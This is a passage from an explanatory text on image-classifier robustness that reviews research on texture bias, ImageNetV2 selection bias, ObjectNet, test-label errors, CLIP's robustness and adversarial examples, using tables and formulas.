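$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that a ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of cue-conflict images, the texture in 48.4%, and something else in the other 39.9%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. This measure ignores the images on which the network named neither the shape nor the texture.

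In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. People told to go by texture still often answered with the shape.

### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized ImageNet. They redrew each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434 and kept the photograph's label. Because the styles were random, they no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the vials would have done the same for Dietterich's bubbles. The repainting removed most of the texture clue, since even after training on the repainted images, the network restricted to 9 × 9 patches now reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

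Kirichenko and colleagues later compared four versions of ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression.

| Training images | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Repainted images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
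| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs only | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

Training on both kinds of image reduced errors on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption, although the training set included none of these corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the shift towards shape, because noise, rain and snow easily distort textures but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

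The table fits this explanation badly. The network with by far the highest shape bias did slightly worse than the ordinary one on corrupted photographs. The network in the last row had a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary one but was more accurate on both kinds of photograph.

Both points have possible replies. The network trained only on repainted images was 16 points worse on ordinary photographs, but it lost only 22 more points to corruption, while the ordinary network lost 36. The first network's unfamiliarity with photographs may have hidden a real benefit. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the network in the last row had learned good shape features but that its last layer still gave more weight to texture. Settling the question required an experiment that changed shape bias without changing everything else.

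### How augmentation affects shape bias

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether CNNs have trouble learning shapes. They trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with labels that followed one or the other. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the reliance on texture seemed to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the design of CNNs.

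Part of the cause turned out to be data augmentation, which means making random changes to the training images. A standard augmentation crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it. Such a crop may show a cat's fur without its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. (Augmentation has other side effects, which researchers have measured with a dataset called ImageNet-X.)

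Distorting the colours and adding blur and noise had the opposite effect to random cropping, raising shape bias to 36.1%. Larger crops, stronger augmentation and longer training raised it to 62.2% without using any paintings. The resulting network's accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on sketches but fell to 71.1% on ordinary photographs.

These results support the first half of the original diagnosis, that the training images cause the reliance on texture. They don't show that this reliance causes errors on corrupted images. A network may be robust to noise and blur simply because it was trained on noisy and blurred images.

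The texture-biased networks had also learned about shape. Hermann and colleagues used only the internal features of an ordinary ResNet-50 to identify the shape in cue-conflict images, and were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% by retraining only the last layer on repainted images, much as they had done with the birds.

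### Removing texture without adding paintings

Repainting images removes their original texture, but it also shows the network objects in many different styles. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used edge maps, which are white-on-black outlines that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding new styles. The researchers also repainted the edge maps and made blends that were half repainted edge map and half original photograph. The blends added variety but kept some of the original texture.

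They trained smaller networks (ResNet-18) on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which makes this comparison fairer than the previous one. The middle columns of the table count answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from those counts.

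| First trained on | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Blends | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs by 2.7 points. Training on blends raised that accuracy by 14.3 points, slightly more than training on repainted photographs did, even though the blends still contained the original textures. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the higher shape bias was mostly a byproduct.

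They ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts edge maps above repainted photographs. The ratio Geirhos and colleagues used reverses that order and makes the result look a little less dramatic. On either measure, edge maps raised shape bias a lot but didn't help.

Edge maps also discard colour and shading, which might have cancelled out some benefit from relying on shape. So the experiment shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, though it may still help. It also seems unnecessary, since the network in the last row of the earlier table became more robust without any increase in shape bias.

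The result held in further tests with 200 classes and with three other networks. For ResNet-50, accuracy on corrupted photographs was 58.0% with ordinary training, 52.2% with edge maps, 78.2% with repainted photographs and 78.1% with blends. Taking styles from other ordinary photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well. Robustness dropped when either ingredient made up nearly all of the blend. This fits the researchers' view that the best training images are varied but still resemble photographs.

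In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a broader relationship by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Shape bias did not reliably predict how well a network performed on new kinds of images, and networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still repeats the original explanation that texture bias plays a key role in performance on corrupted images, although it also cites Gavrikov and Keuper's evidence against such assumptions.

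### Do networks rely on texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures included colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so there was more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

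Burgert and colleagues therefore took normal photographs and suppressed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each classifier kept. CLIP is a network trained on captioned images.

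| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the loss of texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts of an object, and has no inherent bias towards texture.

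But the shuffle was much harsher than the filter. The researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. It is safer to compare people and networks on the same treatment. People lost 2% of their accuracy when texture was reduced, and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. The photographs may not be typical, however, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

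*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the test. Many cue-conflict images are hard to recognize. When CNNs could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either clue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

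Kim and colleagues made separate test images for shape and texture, using classes in which one or the other is especially distinctive. An ordinary ResNet-50 responded about equally to both. Versions of ResNet-50 that responded more strongly to both clues tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, so training a network to ignore texture may discard useful information. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) had already reported that training on both clues raised ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, from 76.4% to 76.9%.

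Some classifiers probably should rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues found that reducing texture did the most harm to networks trained on satellite images, where a field or a residential area looks more like a pattern than an object with an outline.

Several of the original findings still hold. Ordinary CNNs follow texture more often than shape on cue-conflict images, training data and augmentation strongly affect how often they do so, and adding repainted images to the training set makes networks more robust. Researchers still dispute how much CNNs rely on texture in normal photographs. Of the original claims, the claim that a higher shape bias explains the gain in robustness has the least support.

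### Testing a diagnosis after the repair has worked

A repair can succeed even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong, because the repair may have changed several things at once. Repainting broke the link between texture and label, but it also changed the colours and added thousands of styles. Combining the repainted images with the originals doubled the size of the training set. The network in the last row of the first table also had 60 more passes through the ordinary photographs, which might account for its small gain in accuracy on them. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* tests the effect of longer training. Doubling the training time of an ordinary ResNet-101 didn't improve it, whereas the paper's method added 1.0 point.

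Three kinds of control experiment would test the texture diagnosis more directly:

- Remove the suspected cause in a different way. If reliance on texture causes the errors, edge maps should reduce them too. This is the test that Mummadi and colleagues ran, and the diagnosis failed it.
- Keep the suspected cause and make all the other changes. An engineer could divide the 79,434 paintings among the 1,000 classes, so that each class had about 79 of its own. The repainted images would be about as varied as before, but texture would still predict the label. If the diagnosis is right, training on them should help much less.
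- Change the suspected cause by degrees and hold everything else fixed, including the number of images and the training time. Zech and colleagues did this when they varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals. Here, the engineer could vary the share of images whose painting comes from their own class's set. Robustness should then fall steadily as that share rises.

An engineer who only wants a more robust network could keep the repainted images and skip these experiments, but anyone who wants to improve on the repair needs to know why it worked. Using edge maps instead would have left ResNet-50 about 6 points less accurate on corrupted photographs than no repair. Someone who thought texture was the problem would have expected edge maps to work even better than repainting, because they remove texture more thoroughly.

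## Accuracy lost on newly collected photographs

Most of the failures described so far had a suspected cause, such as the background, the hospital or the texture, but in 2019 researchers reported one that had none. They collected new photographs using the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test set, and classifiers trained on ImageNet were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on them than on the original test set.

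Much of this loss came from a statistical bias in how the researchers chose the new photographs. Nobody has found a property of the training images that explains the rest, and most methods designed to make classifiers robust barely reduce the loss. Training on broader collections of web images does reduce it, but researchers can't yet predict which collection will help with which kind of photograph.

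### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of competition had fitted classifiers to one set of test images. ImageNet's makers had gathered candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues did the same with Flickr photographs from a similar period. They showed workers grids of 48 candidates for a class, and at least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it.

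The grids also contained some original test images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed mislabelled ones by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152, a widely used network, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. It should have helped the newest classifiers most on the old test and left them with little to show on the new one, but the ranking hardly changed, and every extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one:

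$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that produces this kind of pattern, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and a classifier is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then

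$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) - d\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ measures the added difficulty. With $d = 0.33$, the formula predicts 67.4% for ResNet-152 and 43.4% for AlexNet, a much older network that actually fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. One number nearly accounts for both, as if someone had made all the photographs slightly harder.

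The researchers also built two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates. The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

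The drop disappeared when the researchers used the images that workers picked most often. They couldn't say what made the other images harder, but suggested small objects, photo filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

### A bias in the selection

The first row of the table is surprising, because images that workers picked as often as the originals should have been about as easy to classify. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was flawed. They illustrate the error with coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads, while the coins in another pile are fair. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the first pile, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

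Selection frequencies based on ten workers are noisy in the same way. The Flickr pool contained many poor candidates, so a candidate that seven of ten workers selected was often a worse image whose frequency was too high by chance. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most poor candidates, so an ImageNet image with the same frequency was more likely to be a good one whose frequency was too low by chance.

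In a simplified version of the problem, a fraction

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

of the new test set has the intended quality, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. Here $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quality varies in the pool. If both are 2, then ten workers per image give 71% of the intended quality and 40 workers give 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original test images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2 had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. They also tested the diagnosis on the original data by varying the suspected cause, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates. When they matched images using five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

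Correcting for the bias left an estimated 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Workers in the two projects may have applied different standards, or the photographs may differ in some other way. Models may also have been tuned somewhat to the old test set, since the corrected results no longer show accuracy improving more on the new test than on the old one.

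The correction explains why ImageNetV2 was harder than its makers intended, but the classifiers still got the harder photographs wrong. Careful people are apparently about equally accurate on both test sets, according to an experiment cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

### Household objects at odd angles

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, varied three things that they thought might confuse classifiers. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects at home, and gave each person randomized instructions about which of four rooms to put the object in, how to turn it, and which of three angles to photograph it from. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom, for example. They discarded about half of the photographs, which left 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are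 also ImageNet classes.

On the classes shared with ImageNet, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the new photographs correctly, while people classified roughly 95% correctly in a preliminary test.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the changes they made in background, rotation and viewpoint. The gap in ResNet-152's accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, they ranked the conditions separately for each class, which exaggerates the differences. A class has only about 40 photographs per background. If the true accuracy were 29% on every background, each measurement would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of four backgrounds would beat the worst by about 15 points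 by chance. ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in other ways, because people used their phones to photograph whatever they owned. The drop is much too large to be due to chance, but the contribution of each factor is uncertain.

Retraining the last layer worked well on Waterbirds but only partly fixed the problem here. ResNet-152's accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight ObjectNet images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 percentage points. Unlike the Waterbirds network, ResNet-152 may never have learned the features it needed, in this case what many objects look like from unusual angles.

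### Wrong labels in the test sets

Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes come from problems with the test labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet test images by hand, with suggestions from AI models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper is a sidewinder from Utah. A third of the images show objects from several classes, although the original test accepts only one answer. Another 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found a similar share, 5%, when they relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*.

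These errors make accuracy scores less informative. Of the 48,114 images with a valid class, 4,150 have the wrong original label, so a classifier that was always right could match at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, nearly reached that limit, matching 91.3%, but it was wrong about 8.6% of the images by the corrected labels. Their figures imply that it gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images. It may have learned these mistakes from ImageNet's training set, or it may confuse the same things that people do.

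The corrections raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model, by much more, from 72.5% to 77.6%. Part of this gain comes from more lenient scoring, because the corrected test accepts any of the objects in an image. When a test label is wrong, the fix is to correct the label, because retraining a classifier to match it would make the classifier worse.

The newer test sets contain errors too, though it is hard to say how many. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer contradicted the corrected label 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it contradicted the existing label 11.2% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which gives

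$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

mislabelled images out of 10,000. They call this a lower bound, but it assumes that the two models make the same mistakes together equally often on both test sets. Since ImageNetV2 is harder, they may well do so more often there.

For ObjectNet, the same method gives 436 wrong labels among the 18,574 photographs of shared classes, or 2.3%. The true number may be higher, but people agreed with about 95% of the labels, so label errors can explain only a small part of an accuracy drop of 40 points or more.

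### Separating robustness from accuracy

Better classifiers do better on almost any test, so a higher score on new photographs doesn't show that a repair made a classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If $\beta(x)$ is the usual accuracy on the new photographs for a classifier that scores $x$ on the original test, then a classifier's effective robustness is

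$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}).$$

They fit $\beta$ on a rescaled axis, but the straight line for ImageNetV2 is close enough for an example. A classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63.1% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is about 6 points. A second classifier that scores 85% on ImageNet and 74.2% on ImageNetV2 is better on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 74.2%.

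Effective robustness can also be misleading. Suppose a change to the training lowers a classifier's accuracy from 75% to 60% on ImageNet and from 63% to 50% on ImageNetV2. For a classifier with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 46.4% on ImageNetV2, so the effective robustness is 3.6 points even though the classifier has become less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new photographs.

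A study of 204 classifiers included 86 with some special protection, such as training on distorted or repainted images. These protections gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A classifier's robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with its robustness on ImageNetV2. The gains from repainting images may therefore help little on new, undistorted photographs.

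The main exceptions were some classifiers trained on much larger datasets, but their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Training on a billion Instagram images gave 1.5 points of effective robustness. One network trained with Google's collection of 300 million images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection scored slightly below the line. The gains didn't seem to come from size alone. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full dataset, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

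### What makes a photograph hard

A more detailed diagnosis might lead to a more targeted repair. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each ImageNet test image with three typical images of its class and mark which of 16 factors differed, including pose, colour, lighting and background. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

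$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on images with the factor}}{\text{error rate on all images}}.$$

One popular network, a Vision Transformer, misclassified 16% of all images. It misclassified about a third of images with an unusual texture, a partly hidden object or an unusual subtype such as a rare breed, just over twice its overall error rate. Most of the 2,200 models in the study also had difficulty with these factors, whatever their design or training method. Wrong labels may be partly responsible, because the original labels are also least accurate on the factors where models do worst.

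Changing the training images to make networks more robust to one factor often affected their robustness to others. Randomly altering the colours made networks more robust to differences in colour and brightness but less robust to differences in pose. Random cropping helped with pose and partly visible objects, and also changed how well networks handled pattern, background and texture.

Alavi's voting model may explain the lost accuracy on unusual poses. A flamingo in an odd position is still pink, so colour may have helped the network recognize it. A network trained to rely less on colour has less evidence to use when the shape is unfamiliar. If so, an engineer can't safely correct the 16 factors one at a time.

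Models trained on larger datasets did better across the factors, but training methods designed for robustness made no significant difference. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data and studying the side effects of augmentation.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The first large improvement came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and training makes an image's list similar to its caption's. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the class whose phrase is most similar. It can do this without training on ImageNet. Typical ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

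CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). The experiments with random subsets had already suggested that training set size was not the cause. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

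They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness using almost no language. They took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, which do produce robust models under CLIP training, and trained a network on the images alone. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with their captions. The wording of the text phrases and CLIP's loss function didn't explain the robustness either.

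Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let engineers use web images that nobody has sorted into classes. The experiments are convincing evidence that captions add little robustness directly. The evidence about diversity is less specific, because the researchers inferred its role by ruling out the alternatives and didn't identify which differences between the Flickr photographs and ImageNet mattered.

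Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, looked for those differences by training CLIP models on six web sources. No source was best on every test. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. Carefully curated images from Wikipedia did not consistently give better results than loosely filtered ones.

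A model trained on half Flickr photographs and half images from LAION, a large web collection, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. This was still true when Nguyen and colleagues used all the images from both sources, doubling the size of the training set. A model trained on mixed sources can therefore be less robust to a particular shift than one trained on the best source alone.

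Another possible explanation for CLIP's success is that web collections contain images much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches, and in ImageNet's training set for 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with nothing similar there.

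To test this explanation, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to that test image. A CLIP model trained on the remaining LAION images was only slightly less accurate on the corresponding test, so the removed images were not the main cause.

Similarity still mattered at a larger scale. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the 50 to 150 million images most similar to a test set, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the least similar images did little harm, and 100 million well-chosen images were enough to match the original performance. CLIP's success here seems to depend on a very large number of moderately similar images, with no small group of them being essential.

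### Whether broader data repaired the failure

CLIP's smaller drop shows that classifiers can overcome much of the added difficulty in ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the biased selection alone lowered ordinary classifiers' accuracy by about 8 points, more than the 6 points that CLIP lost in total.

However, part of the difference may arise because ImageNet classifiers train on images from the same collection as the original test, which could raise their accuracy on that test but not on new photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 2.67% of the original test images in ImageNet's training set, compared with 0.14% in LAION. If a classifier would otherwise have got a quarter of those 2.67% wrong, the duplicates add only about 0.7 percentage points to its accuracy on the original test, but subtler similarities could add more.

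Newer models are much more accurate on ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues don't report accuracies on it, but a minimum can be calculated from their figures. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for 11,916 of the 18,574 photographs of shared classes, and that answer matched the label 91% of the time. Each model therefore classified at least 58% of the photographs correctly, twice ResNet-152's 29%. The same calculation gives at least 60% on ImageNetV2, but that minimum is too low to show progress because a classifier from 2018 had already reached 72%.

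Among the relabelled ImageNet images with a single correct label, 410 show a toy, a drawing or another imitation of the real object. GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate on these than on single-label images overall, and SigLIP2-g was 3.8 points less accurate. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, lost 9.8 points. With so few images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language explains the smaller losses, but the experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the images that come with the language. The models also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

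Broader data probably repaired part of the failure without a diagnosis. "More diverse images" is too vague to count as one, because an engineer couldn't use it to predict that Reddit pictures will help with ObjectNet or that adding a second source will dilute the benefit of the first. The engineer has to find that out by training on each source and testing on photographs like those the classifier will be used on. This takes a lot of computation, since even the reduced CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained took several days each on eight specialized processors.

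## Adversarial examples and patterns people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labeled correctly until someone altered it, too slightly for people to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist such changes, includes for comparison an ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.78% of normal test images and 0% of altered ones.

Much of this weakness comes from faint patterns in the training images that predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because doing so lowers the loss. People can't see them, so Bob would find nothing by looking through the photographs. Changing the dataset still helps, but the training images have to be altered continually while the network learns. The best networks trained this way classify about three quarters of the altered test images correctly.

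### How small the changes are

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If $x$ is the photograph and $\delta$ is the list of changes, the usual limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

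Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value move by at most 8 steps. Another common limit applies to the total change, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le 0.5$. If the change is spread equally across all values, each can move by about 2.3 steps.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Moving each value by 8/255 in its most harmful direction changes the total by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6, which could easily reverse the answer. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the total by only about 0.17, because most of the changes cancel out. This explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces networks that are so easy to fool.

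### Features that don't survive small changes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks are relying on something real. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0.$$

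It is robust if it still agrees, on average, after the most harmful change within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Suppose the shape of the ears has an average agreement of 0.8, and a small change can lower it by 0.1. That feature is robust, because 0.7 remains. A faint pattern in the fur might have an average agreement of 0.6, but if a small change can lower it by 2, to −1.4, the pattern points to the wrong class. The ordinary loss function doesn't distinguish between the two features, so a network will use both.

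Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with two experiments that changed only the training images.

### Images rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features cause the problem, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust network, even with ordinary training. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them out:

1. They trained a network to resist small changes, using a method called adversarial training, described below.
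2. For each training photograph $x$, they picked another photograph at random. Over 1,000 small steps, they adjusted its pixels until the robust network's internal features were nearly the same for both images. In symbols, they looked for an image $x_r$ that minimizes $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, where $g$ gives the features that feed the network's last layer.
3. They gave the rebuilt image the label of $x$.
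4. They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs, with and without adversarial changes.

The starting photograph was chosen at random, so anything left over from it was unrelated to the label. Only the features the robust network used could help a new network. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

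| Training | Normal images | Total change up to 0.25 | Total change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing the images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control shows that the rebuilding process alone didn't cause this gain. Much stronger attacks lowered the new network's accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so the gain wasn't due to a weak test either.

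This method is of little practical use as a repair, because building the training set requires a network that is already robust, and the new network is much less robust than that one. But the result is good evidence for the diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause had the predicted effect.

### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones misleading:

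1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training photograph to the next class in the list, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They altered each photograph slightly, with a total change of at most 0.5, so that the network would classify it as the new class.
4. They trained a new network on these images with the new labels, then tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

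Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network scored 43.7% on the test, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that learned only what people see would label every cat a deer and score close to 0%. The altered cats must have contained a faint pattern that also occurs in real photographs of deer, because nothing else in the training set could have taught the network to recognize deer.

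When the researchers assigned the new classes at random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed assignment and 87.9% with the random one. The random results are weaker evidence because, as Gabriel Goh showed in a comment on the paper, the changes can also slightly strengthen visible features of the assigned class. This can't explain the results with the fixed assignment, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and also found good accuracy on normal ones.

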